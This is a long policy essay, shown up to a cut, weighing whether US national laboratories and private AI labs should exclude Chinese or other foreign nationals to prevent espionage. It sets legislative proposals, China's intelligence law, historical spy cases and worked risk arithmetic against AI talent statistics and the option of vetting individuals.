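Emil Michael used Anthropic's Chinese employees as an argument against buying from the company, but he didn't ask it to remove them. Other American politicians want rules that would keep such people out. Exclusion by nationality means denying access to everyone of a given nationality, or to all foreign nationals, without looking at the individual. In January 2026 eleven Republican senators asked for a ban on Chinese nationals at the Energy Department's national laboratories, partly to protect AI research there. Their letter appears in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office. The same reasoning can be applied to private AI labs, and in its strongest form it runs as follows:

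1. AI labs hold technology that foreign intelligence services are trying to steal.
2. Recruiting or pressuring an insider is a practical way to get it.
3. Some states, above all China, can compel their citizens to help, by law or by threatening relatives at home.
4. Vetting cannot reliably detect who is under such pressure, or who will be.
5. Excluding these citizens therefore prevents more harm than it causes.

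Under this argument, an engineer who detests the Chinese Communist Party is still a risk if the police can visit her parents, so excluding her doesn't imply that she is disloyal. The FBI draws a similar distinction in a statement MeriTalk quotes: "the adversary is not the Chinese people". The senators, however, wrote that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP". They gave no evidence for this prediction about thousands of people, and their argument doesn't depend on it.

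### The debate over the national laboratories

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories work on everything from astrophysics to nuclear weapons. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission to use their expertise to advance American AI. The senators wrote that about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, were approved for access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025, *Cotton, Lee to Wright* (2026), also from Senator Tom Cotton's office, gives about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs. These figures cover access to all kinds of work, much of it unclassified, so they do not show how many people could reach anything secret.

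In February 2025 the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources held a hearing, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*. Paul Dabbar, who had overseen the Department of Energy's laboratories in Trump's first term, wanted the department to refuse all visitors from adversary states and grant waivers where necessary, instead of approving visitors one by one. He complained that officials had delegated too many approvals to the laboratories. Anna Puglisi, formerly the government's senior counterintelligence officer for East Asia, said that Beijing can put immense pressure on Chinese scientists. But she opposed both "closing our doors" and ignoring the problem, and thought that either would help China.

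Cotton also argued from reciprocity, asking why America should admit Chinese and Russian scientists when those countries do not admit Americans to equivalent sites. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it has little bearing on security, because a Chinese spy at Los Alamos would be just as dangerous if China opened its own weapons laboratories to Americans.

In November 1999, Congress closed the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) to visitors from "sensitive" countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The ban lasted less than a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000). In 2024, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 17–0 for a ban covering all 17 Energy Department laboratories. The department objected, and Congress adopted only a narrower rule for nuclear security work,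 as Ambrose (2024) reported in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*.

That rule is now in the U.S. Code, under *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*. Cotton and Senator Mike Lee have proposed a broader rule, and Representative Pat Harrigan has drafted a House version, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), or GATE Act.

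| | Law in force since April 2025 | House draft of the GATE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Non-public areas for nuclear security work at the weapons laboratories, weapons plants and naval propulsion sites | All 17 national laboratories |
| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The same four and Cuba |
| Permanent residents | Exempt | Exempt |
| Waivers | Case by case, with notice to Congress 30 days before admission | Case by case, with notice to Congress within 30 days afterwards |

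Cotton's office blamed Democrats on the Senate energy committee for blocking the Senate bill. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee tried a different approach, ExecutiveGov reported, approving a bill that would deny intelligence funding to national laboratories unless they restrict nationals of certain countries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated 8 December, includes an intelligence authorisation act. Both intelligence committees have proposed wider restrictions in bills of this kind. The ban now in force covers only nuclear security sites.

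None of these measures applies to Anthropic or OpenAI. Telling a private employer whom it may trust is also a bigger step than barring people from the government's own laboratories, and it raises questions of employment law.

### Targets and insiders

Few people on either side dispute that foreign intelligence services target advanced research. According to The Washington Times (2025), American officials disclosed in the late 1990s that Chinese agents had obtained secrets about at least seven nuclear warheads. But investigators found it very difficult to trace such losses to a person. Their best-known suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, was a naturalised American born in Taiwan, so a ban on Chinese nationals would not have applied to him. He spent nine months in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling classified data, but prosecutors never proved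 that he had spied.

Critics can reply that the national laboratories publish much of their work, so China does not need a spy to get it. A House investigation counted more than 4,000 joint papers with Chinese institutions, according to ANI's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). This objection is weaker for frontier AI labs, which keep their best methods secret.

The evidence that insiders are a practical route for theft is also fairly strong. The specialists RAND consulted rated recruiting an employee as feasible for attackers at every skill level, and Linwei Ding took secrets from Google for more than a year before the company found out. It is less clear whether excluding researchers by nationality would close that route or just change whom a foreign service approaches. Geraldine Richmond, an American chemist who ran the laboratories' science programmes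 under President Biden, told the Senate hearing that she had received a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work. She mentioned it while discussing whether China might recruit experts the government had dismissed. Senator Martin Heinrich added that financial distress is probably the leading sign that someone is open to recruitment. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who was behind on his mortgage, sold secrets to Chinese intelligence, and a jury convicted him in 2018.

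Supporters of exclusion can answer that approaching an American is harder and riskier. An American may report the offer to the FBI, and the recruiter can't put pressure on him through his parents. If China had to rely on Americans, it would probably recruit fewer people. That is plausible, but it means the benefit of exclusion is the added difficulty of recruiting Americans rather than foreign nationals, which nobody has measured.

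Another argument for exclusion is that scientists who go home can lawfully use the skills they learned abroad, which even the best vetting for spies would not prevent. According to a private intelligence report cited by MeriTalk, 162 Chinese nationals moved to Chinese institutions between 1987 and 2021 after working at Los Alamos. But that is fewer than five people a year, and a ban might also send home some who would have stayed.

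### What China's National Intelligence Law requires

Advocates of exclusion usually cite China's National Intelligence Law, passed in June 2017, to support the claim about compulsion. Under Article 7, organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in the translation used by Tanner (2017) in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to call on them for that help. Tanner translates the key verb there as "demand", while a translation in the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* has the milder "request".

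Cotton and Lee told the Energy Department that the law binds every Chinese citizen "regardless of where they reside". The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, makes the same claim. The law's text gives this reading some support. Tanner notes that it describes intelligence work as collecting information at home or abroad, and nowhere expressly allows a person to refuse. Agencies can punish people who "obstruct" their work, but the law does not specify whether merely declining to help counts as obstruction. In 2019, the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling found no geographical limit in the text and concluded that the law could apply to Chinese citizens living abroad.

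Other lawyers read China's National Intelligence Law more narrowly. The Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued in an opinion for the telecoms company Huawei that Huawei's employees outside China are not subject to the law's territorial jurisdiction. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University called Article 7 "often misunderstood", according to a hostile reply in The Diplomat, *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019). Defenders of the law also point to the words "according to law" in Article 7, and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights. Zhong Lun's opinion deserves some caution because its client had a lot to lose, but its point about jurisdiction is serious. Article 7 does not mention citizens abroad, and the duty it places on every citizen does not necessarily apply to those in California.

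American counterintelligence officials were more cautious than the senators. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned businesses that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese nationals employed locally by American firms to help with intelligence work. The warning was about American firms in China, where the police can visit their offices.

Some legal scholars think the wording matters much less than either side supposes. Donald Clarke of George Washington University criticised the Zhong Lun opinion in 2019, arguing that Chinese law does little to restrain the Chinese government. Jeremy Daum of Yale made a related argument in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024). This seems the best view of the law's reach abroad. However Article 7 is read, Chinese officers cannot arrest an engineer in San Francisco for ignoring it, but they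 can threaten her family with or without the law.

### Relatives, passports and green cards

The argument is therefore stronger if it rests on pressure from Beijing rather than legal duty. Puglisi testified that Beijing's treatment of its critics puts people in "untenable situations", and that Americans do foreign colleagues a disservice by not discussing it. Neither of the senators' letters names a laboratory scientist whom Beijing forced to spy. This doesn't show that coercion is rare, since victims may keep quiet, but its frequency is unknown.

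Pressure of this kind depends on where a person's relatives live, and nationality is only a rough guide to that. Beijing has an obvious hold over an engineer whose parents live in Shanghai, whether that engineer is a naturalised American or a Chinese citizen with a green card. It has much less hold over a Chinese engineer on a work visa whose whole family has moved to Canada. Of these three, both the law in force and the GATE Act would exclude only the engineer on the work visa.

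The green card exemption is especially hard to reconcile with the argument from the intelligence law, because Article 7 binds a Chinese citizen with a green card as much as one on a visa. The senators seem to recognize this, since they complained that the 3,200 figure left out permanent residents, of whom there are "likely hundreds, perhaps thousands" more in the laboratories.

Supporters can reply that a rule need not be perfect to be useful. Citizenship and immigration status are easy to check, while finding out where everyone's relatives live is slow and intrusive. Permanent residents have also committed to living in America. These are fair reasons for exempting green card holders, but they rest on administrative convenience and weaken the claim that a ban removes the people a foreign state can most easily compel.

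### Why the senators distrust vetting

The senators argued that vetting is not enough. They said that more Chinese nationals come to the laboratories than the Energy Department's counterintelligence office can examine, that China hides people's links to the Communist Party, and that Beijing can compel even a scientist who has no such links.

The shortage of investigators is the easiest argument to answer, because the department could hire more people or admit fewer visitors until the checks catch up. The Cipher Brief's *America's Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage*, an opinion article, agrees that screening is overwhelmed but calls blanket bans a "draconian" fix. It proposes AI screening, including voice analysis to detect people who may be a risk. It gives no error rates for these tools, and a tool that wrongly flagged a few per cent of thousands of researchers would give the overstretched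 investigators a lot more work.

Hidden links are a more serious problem, but Dabbar's testimony suggests that investigators can find some of them. He said his department had discovered people at the laboratories who were also working for China, including on nuclear weapons. Department policy had allowed outside employment in China until then, so some of these people may not have tried to hide it. A scientist who deliberately concealed a second employer would be harder to find.

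The senators' best point is that an employee could be coerced in the future, which a background check cannot rule out. A lab can respond by limiting what each employee can access and watching for unusual copying, which may catch a coerced engineer. These controls would also catch an American thief. They work less well against someone who memorizes what they hear instead of copying files, and exclusion does have an advantage in that case.

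The waivers in the GATE Act are hard to reconcile with the claim that vetting cannot work. To grant one, the Energy Secretary must consult counterintelligence officials and certify that the benefits of admitting a particular person outweigh the risks. That judgement about an individual relies on much the same information as vetting. Supporters could answer that officials can examine fifty people far more thoroughly than three thousand. This is true, but a cap on numbers would also let officials examine each person more carefully.

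Nationality can also be grounds for closer review rather than refusal. Berkeley Lab, one of the 17, must get approval from an Energy Department under secretary before admitting anyone who is a citizen of, was born in, or is affiliated with a country on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. Naturalized American citizens are exempt. Dabbar wanted similar senior approval for all nationals of risky countries, as well as a broader ban.

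### Whether nationality predicts spying

The Manhattan Project is a useful test because historians now know the names of several of its spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, was born in Germany. He became a British subject in 1942 and came to America the next year with a group of British scientists, and the Army relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. Theodore Hall, a physicist who offered the Soviets similar information in 1944, was born in New York. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos who passed sketches of the bomb's explosive parts to his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, was also born there. Historians identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, and he was a New Yorker too.

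None of the four was a Soviet citizen, so a ban on Soviet nationals would have stopped none of them. A ban on Germans would have missed Fuchs because he was no longer German. Only a ban on all foreign nationals would have kept him out, along with the rest of the British group and Enrico Fermi, who was an Italian citizen until July 1944. That ban would still have let in Hall, Greenglass and Seborer. It would also have let in George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked at Oak Ridge, because he was born in Iowa.

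These cases leave open whether nationality helps predict spying. The Army did not let Soviet citizens work at Los Alamos, so nobody can know how many of them would have spied. The Soviet services could recruit other people largely because some Western scientists believed in communism. China has far fewer ideological admirers among American engineers today, so it may depend more on family ties, money and pressure. If so, nationality could predict spying for China better than it predicted spying for the Soviet Union.

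In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, counted 1,485 people identified as having committed espionage or related crimes on American soil from 1990 to 2019, about 60% of them foreign-born. Foreign-born residents were roughly six times as likely as people born in America to commit such a crime and be identified, with a yearly chance of about 1 in 2.2 million against 1 in 13.1 million.

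That ratio does not apply directly to an AI lab. It is based on birthplace rather than nationality, and many foreign-born people are American citizens, whom no current proposal would exclude. Nowrasteh's category is also broad. Mexico is among the five leading birthplaces, which would be surprising if the category covered only people who stole secrets for foreign governments. Like the known cases at AI companies, the figures depend on where investigators look and whom prosecutors charge. Finally, the comparison is with the whole population, where few people have access to secrets, whereas everyone at a frontier lab works near them.

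In *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), Katherine Herbig, a researcher for the Pentagon's personnel security centre, studied Americans who had spied since 1947. She found that offenders since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties. This supports the idea that connections abroad matter, but these spies were Americans, and many held security clearances, so a rule based on current citizenship would not have excluded them. Taken together, the studies make it likely that nationals of some states pose a higher average risk, but they also suggest that birthplace, relatives and foreign contacts may be better indicators of risk than citizenship.

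### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how much a difference in average risk would matter. Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, of whom 400 are nationals of a state of concern. Each of the 400 has a 1 in 500 chance of being a spy, and each of the other 1,600 has a 1 in 2,000 chance. The average risk is four times as high among the 400. The expected number of spies in each group is:

- Nationals of the state of concern: 400 × 1/500 = 0.8
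- Everyone else: 1,600 × 1/2,000 = 0.8

The second group is larger but lower-risk, so each group is expected to contain 0.8 spies. Excluding the 400 therefore removes half of the expected total of 1.6 and shuts out 500 people for every spy. Screening everyone stops more spies than exclusion if it catches more than half of them.

One successful spy may be enough to steal a model's weights, so the chance that a lab has at least one also matters. The table assumes that each person's risk is independent and, unless stated otherwise, that the lab doesn't replace the people it excludes.

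| Policy | Expected spies remaining | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.6 | 80% |
| Exclude the 400 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Exclude the 400 and hire 400 lower-risk people | 1.0 | 63% |
| Screen everyone, catching half | 0.8 | 55% |
| Screen everyone, catching three-quarters | 0.4 | 33% |
| Exclude the 400 and screen the rest, catching three-quarters | 0.2 | 18% |

Exclusion halves the expected number of spies, but the lab is still more likely than not to have at least one. If the lab fills the empty posts with people from the lower-risk group, the expected number rises by 0.2, and screening everyone instead would need to catch only 37.5% of spies to match exclusion.

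The last row is the best answer that a supporter of exclusion can give, because a lab can both screen and exclude. Exclusion always halves the expected number of spies whom screening misses, so it removes fewer as screening improves. With no screening, exclusion removes 0.8 expected spies. If screening catches three-quarters of spies, excluding the 400 people as well removes only another 0.2, while the lab still loses all 400.

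Supporters might also object that screening works worse on people whom a foreign state has coerced or carefully prepared. Suppose it catches 80% of spies in the larger group but only 20% among the 400. It then catches 0.64 expected spies in the larger group and 0.16 among the 400, for a total of 0.8, the same number that exclusion removes. If screening catches less than 20% among the 400, exclusion removes more. How well screening works on this group therefore matters more than how well it works in general.

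Critics can instead assume that the foreign service responds to the ban by recruiting harder among the remaining 1,600 staff, doubling the chance that any one of them is a spy to 1 in 1,000. The lab would then have 1.6 expected spies, as many as before the ban.

Labs do not publish how many nationals of each country they employ or what those employees can access. Nobody knows what share of spies screening would find, or how common spying is in either group, since known cases leave out the uncaught spies, who matter most. The Energy Department's figures are better than anything available for the AI companies, but they count visits, assignments and jobs, not how many of those people ever passed on a secret.

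## What exclusion would cost in talent

The hypothetical lab in the last section excluded 400 people to remove 0.8 expected spies, but the example left out the value of the work those 400 would have done. That value is hard to estimate because frontier labs do not publish how many of their researchers are foreign nationals. Several research groups have instead counted leading AI researchers, mostly sorting them by where they were born or took their first degree rather than by citizenship. Their figures for foreign researchers therefore include many American citizens and green card holders whom a ban might not affect.

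The loss of talent also depends on whom the rule covers. A ban on Chinese nationals would exclude far fewer people than a ban on all foreign nationals, and the two bans would affect different parts of the industry.

### Who does AI research in America

The most quoted figure is that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in *Voices of Innovation* in July 2023. CSET chose the researchers by their number of publications, their citations and their h-index, which combines the two. The sample was small, with 50 people from China, the most common place of origin, followed by 14 from India, 10 from Britain and 9 from Taiwan. It also favoured people with long publication records, who are more likely than a lab's younger engineers to have become citizens.

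A longer series of counts covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covered the 2019 and 2022 conferences and treated the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. After MacroPolo closed, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* repeated the count for 2025 with a much larger sample of more than 10,000 authors.

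| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| First degree from China, among those working in the United States | 27% | 38% | about 42% |

The last figure for 2025 is MacroPolo's 38% plus the four-point rise that Carnegie reports. The Economist made its own count for *China is winning the AI talent race*, using 600 randomly chosen papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the same conference, and got about 35%. Only the first figure suggests that American institutions have become more dependent on Chinese graduates since 2022, but in both counts Chinese graduates make up more than a third of these institutions' NeurIPS authors.

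NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, so the number of authors working in America probably more than doubled even though their share fell from 59% to 34%. The number in China grew much faster, so America's falling share does not mean that its researchers are leaving.

MacroPolo's 38% also circulates in a different version, but the original 2022 version is the more trustworthy one. In the original tracker, it is the share of authors working in the United States in 2022 who took their first degree in China. Just Security instead gives it as the share of all authors at NeurIPS 2024 and similar conferences, and adds that 72% of China-educated researchers work in America. Those numbers match a "Version 3.0" of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* on an archive site, which also carries a notice from MacroPolo that the think tank has closed and will publish no new work.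 Version 3.0 also has only 11% of China-educated researchers still working in China. Carnegie found 69% in 2025, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that The Economist counted nearly 70%.

None of these counts describes a frontier lab. Labs keep their best methods secret, so some of their most important researchers publish little or nothing. In the table's two rows on first degrees, a Tsinghua graduate counts as Chinese even if he has since become an American citizen.

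The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, found that non-citizens earned nearly half of AI-relevant doctorates at American universities. A lab that could hire only citizens would have to forgo nearly half of each year's doctoral graduates or wait for them to naturalise.

The effect of a ban on start-up founders would depend on which nationalities it covered. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), from IFP, a think tank that favours more skilled immigration, cites an earlier CSET study of Forbes magazine's 2019 list of 50 promising American AI start-ups. Immigrants had founded or co-founded 66% of them, and the most common countries of origin were India and Israel. A ban on Chinese nationals would have missed most of these immigrant founders, but a ban on all foreign nationals might have caught many of them early in their careers,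 since an estimated 72% first came on student visas.

The NeurIPS figures also give a rough upper limit on the loss. Authors working in America are 34% of the total, and 35–42% of them have Chinese first degrees, so this group makes up 12–14% of all authors. If all of them moved to China, America's share would fall to 20–22% and China's would rise to 53–55%. No proposal would have an effect that large, because most would exempt citizens and green card holders and apply only to certain workplaces.

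### Whether Chinese researchers stay

Excluding foreign researchers loses less talent if they would have left anyway. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, 100 of whom had a first degree from China and worked at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

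Most stayed despite visa delays, a pandemic and a public campaign of prosecutions. But the group was only 100 people, and they were already established in America by 2019. The ten who went to China were also unusually influential. Two founded start-ups and two took leading jobs at large technology companies. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download, and many American start-ups build on them.

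Research on DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, in a study for the Hoover Institution (2026), traced the careers of 356 researchers who wrote the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they knew, 145 (53.5%) had never worked or studied outside Chinese institutions. Eighty had once had an American affiliation, and most of those were now in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them had also gone back.

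Johnston and Zegart conclude that America has a problem keeping the people it trains. Their data cannot show how large that problem is, because a list of DeepSeek's authors is bound to include many people who chose to work for a Chinese company. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people working in America over time, which is the right way to measure how many leave. The DeepSeek data better support a different conclusion, that China can now build a frontier team mostly from people who never needed an American university or visa.

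The larger change is among people who never come to the United States. Carnegie found that the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The United States still gains far more researchers than it loses, but the imbalance with China is shrinking. For every researcher of American origin working in China, 46 of Chinese origin worked in the United States in 2022, and 30 did in 2025.

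### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. They accused many of these scientists of failing to declare Chinese jobs or funding to an American funder, rather than of passing secrets to Beijing.

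Several of the prosecutions failed. The government dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee won an acquittal after a judge concluded that he had been caught in confusing rules about his work in China, according to Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance*. Others succeeded. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard, of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences. The department announced on 23 February 2022 that it was ending the programme.

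The Initiative did not bar anyone from a job because of their nationality, so it is only an indirect guide to what a ban would do. It is still useful because researchers have measured how scientists reacted when they thought the government suspected them as a group.

*Caught in the crossfire*, a 2023 study in the journal PNAS by Xie, Lin and colleagues, combined two kinds of evidence. The first was the addresses that authors give on their papers. The researchers used a database of more than 200 million papers to find scientists of Chinese descent who had moved from an American institution to one abroad. After the Initiative began, departures rose by 75%, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies the Chinese economy.

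Between December 2021 and March 2022, they also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had considered leaving the country, and 45% were avoiding applications for federal grants, yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. The survey probably overstates the fear, since worried people had more reason to answer, and far more people consider emigrating than do it. The figure on grants may matter more than the one on leaving, because scientists who stay but stop applying do less research and don't appear in counts of departures.

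There is some evidence of that effect in medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began its own investigations of undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scholars who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences after the investigations began, and that their papers had less impact. In 12 interviews, most of the scientists described harm to their research, and two had lost their NIH funding for several years.

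*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes as tensions rose, so about 85 came for every 100 who would have come before. The paper used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period so that anything that affected both equally cancels out.

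### What the studies cannot separate

The Initiative is only one possible cause of the rise in departures. Departures had been increasing since about 2010, eight years before the Initiative began. The number of Chinese scientists in America was also growing, and a larger group produces more departures even if its members are no more likely to leave. Growth of 10% a year would make the group a third larger after three years, which would account for a sizeable part of a 75% rise.

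In February 2020, early in the pandemic, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals who had recently been in China, and China soon restricted travel too. Some scientists went home to be near their parents, and others could not get back to America. The difference-in-differences design removes only effects that were equal for all foreign students, so it does not fully remove the effect of the travel rules, which were especially hard on people from China. In 2020 Trump also suspended entry for some Chinese graduate students whom his administration linked to China's military. That was also an American restriction, but it kept students out directly, while the Initiative could only discourage them.

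Meanwhile China had more to offer. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that China had few opportunities to work at the forefront of AI ten years ago, while Chinese companies now train models close to the best in the world. Damien Ma, who co-wrote Carnegie's 2025 count, told reporters that both push and pull factors were at work, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). A larger salary in Beijing and a hostile customs officer in San Francisco may both influence a researcher's decision to move, but a change of address on a paper doesn't show why the researcher moved.

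*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 professors of Chinese descent in American computer science departments and found that about half had started after 2018. That suggests the Initiative did not stop universities from hiring them. But the study omits professors who left their jobs, which makes recent hires a larger share of those counted.

Together, these studies make it likely that suspicion drove some scientists away and kept some students from coming, though nobody can reliably say how many. The effect on established AI researchers appears to have been small, since 87 of the 100 in Sheehan and Zhuang's study stayed. That doesn't mean a ban would have a small effect, because those researchers put up with suspicion in return for some of the best research jobs in the world, and a ban would take those jobs away.

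### The case of Qian Xuesen

Opponents of exclusion often cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States trained and later lost. He came from China on a scholarship in 1935, earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he held a security clearance while still a Chinese citizen. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

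In June 1950 the government withdrew Qian Xuesen's security clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it, and no court ever convicted him of spying. When he tried to leave for China that summer, officials seized his papers and held him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but also forbade him to leave, since he knew too much about rockets. He spent five years under watch in California. Dan Kimball, a former Navy Secretary who knew him, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian sailed in September 1955, after the United States and China had negotiated over Americans held in China. From 1956 he led the research programme that produced China's first ballistic missiles.

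Qian's case shows that a government can drive a valuable scientist to work for a rival, and that one person can matter a great deal to a country with few experts. It doesn't show how often this happens. Many scientists lost their clearances in those years and stayed in America, and their cases aren't remembered as warnings. China would surely have built missiles without Qian, with Soviet help and other scientists who had studied abroad, although it might have taken longer. He also lost his clearance over an accusation about his politics, not under a rule against Chinese citizens, so his case is at least as much a warning about vetting individuals badly as about excluding foreigners.

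If the Army had never cleared a Chinese citizen for secret rocket work, America would have lost Qian's wartime research. A supporter of restriction can argue that he would also have had less to take home, but his application for citizenship suggests that he meant to stay. Once the government had driven him to want to leave, it had no good choice, because it could not hold him forever and his knowledge would go with him.

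### Knowledge that goes home

Supporters of restriction can respond to the talent figures by pointing out that researchers who lawfully return home take their skills with them, so a lab that employs them is partly training its competitors. DeepSeek's 80 authors with American affiliations are among the most cited on its papers, which suggests that China benefits from such returns.

That is a real drawback of openness, but most of these researchers learned their skills at universities and from published work, which would stay open to them under a ban on working at frontier labs. A ban would only stop them from learning a lab's methods on the inside and taking them home. By Sheehan and Zhuang's figures, about one in ten went to China over six years, so to keep that one from taking methods home, labs would lose the work of the other nine. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how valuable the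 methods are and how soon they go out of date. It looks more worthwhile for a lab guarding a single decisive method than for one whose lead depends on finding new methods every few months.

The nine would keep working elsewhere, and if some of them joined Chinese labs, China would gain the talent America lost. It would not gain those who went to London, Toronto or an American university. The risk is greatest with Chinese nationals, who can now find frontier work at home in their own language. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, which favours a less military American foreign policy, describes a "capture effect" by which America has kept many of the best Chinese students over four decades. In that view, Washington worries about having trained China's talent and overlooks how much of it stayed in America.

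### Whether others could fill the gap

Supporters of exclusion can answer that the labs would find replacements. This is often true for a single company. Frontier labs pay extremely well and can hire from universities and smaller firms, so a lab that loses a Chinese engineer loses only the difference between her and the next-best candidate. That difference is greatest when the engineer built a system that few colleagues understand.

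America as a whole could not make up the loss by hiring homegrown researchers. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, reports that only 18% of top AI researchers in 2022 had started out in America, compared with 47% in China. The American share had fallen to 13% by 2025, according to Carnegie. A student who begins university in 2027 will usually not finish a doctorate until well into the 2030s, so better schools and more scholarships would do little for labs that expect the decisive advances within a few years. IFP also sees signs of an earlier shortage between 2015 and 2019, when employment of computer research scientists in America grew by 73% and their average pay rose by 27%, about four times as fast as pay nationally.

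Researchers from allied and friendly countries could fill part of the gap if the rule excluded only nationals of China and a few other states, rather than all foreign nationals. But if 57% of leading researchers started out in China and 13% in America, only 30% came from the rest of the world, and every other country is competing for them. South Korea already keeps 77% of its own, and India's share of the total has fallen since 2022.

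Replacing foreign researchers with citizens is most realistic when a restriction covers a small part of a lab's work. A company with thousands of staff can probably find twenty citizens to guard its model weights or test a model for weapons knowledge, and the foreign researchers it keeps off those tasks can still work on everything else. If the restriction covers every frontier model, those researchers have hardly any AI research left to do at the company.

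## Vetting individuals, and what employment law allows

A lab that keeps its foreign researchers still has to decide what each of them may access. Personnel vetting means examining a person's record, contacts and finances to make that decision. Two engineers of the same nationality, including two Americans, can therefore receive different access.

### Clearances and the exception for foreign nationals

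A security clearance is a government finding that a person may see classified information. The government investigates the person and decides under its own rules, so a lab cannot grant a clearance. But most of a frontier lab's secrets are not classified, and the lab can do its own vetting for access to them, within the limits of employment law.

Foreign nationals do not qualify for a security clearance, even if they have green cards. The main alternative is a Limited Access Authorization. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), describes how it works. The authorisation lets a foreign national see classified information for one programme or project, up to Secret but not Top Secret, and it ends with the project. If the holder sees anything outside its scope, the government treats that as a compromise of classified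 information.

A Pentagon checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways reserves the authorisation for people with a rare skill the Pentagon urgently needs, and only if no citizen who has or could get a clearance is available. The employer must first obtain an export licence or a decision from a government disclosure official. Investigators then run the kind of background check they use for Top Secret, even though the person will never see anything above Secret. Applicants get no provisional access while they wait.

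If the government required clearances for AI work on code-breaking, as Reuters reported it was considering, a British cryptographer at an American lab would have to show that no American could do her job. If the work were Top Secret, she could not do it at all.

### What goes into a technology control plan

Vetting is useful only if the lab can act on the result by opening some systems to a person and closing others. Companies that handle export-controlled technology set this out in a technology control plan. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) ask the plan to describe how the company will keep controlled technology from foreign persons who have no permission to receive it. *Technology Control Plans Best Practices* lists six elements that the export regulations expect: management commitment, physical security,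 information security, staff screening, training and self-auditing. At a lab, the work might go as follows:

1. Sort the technology. The lab identifies which code, documents and tools need an export licence, and for which countries.
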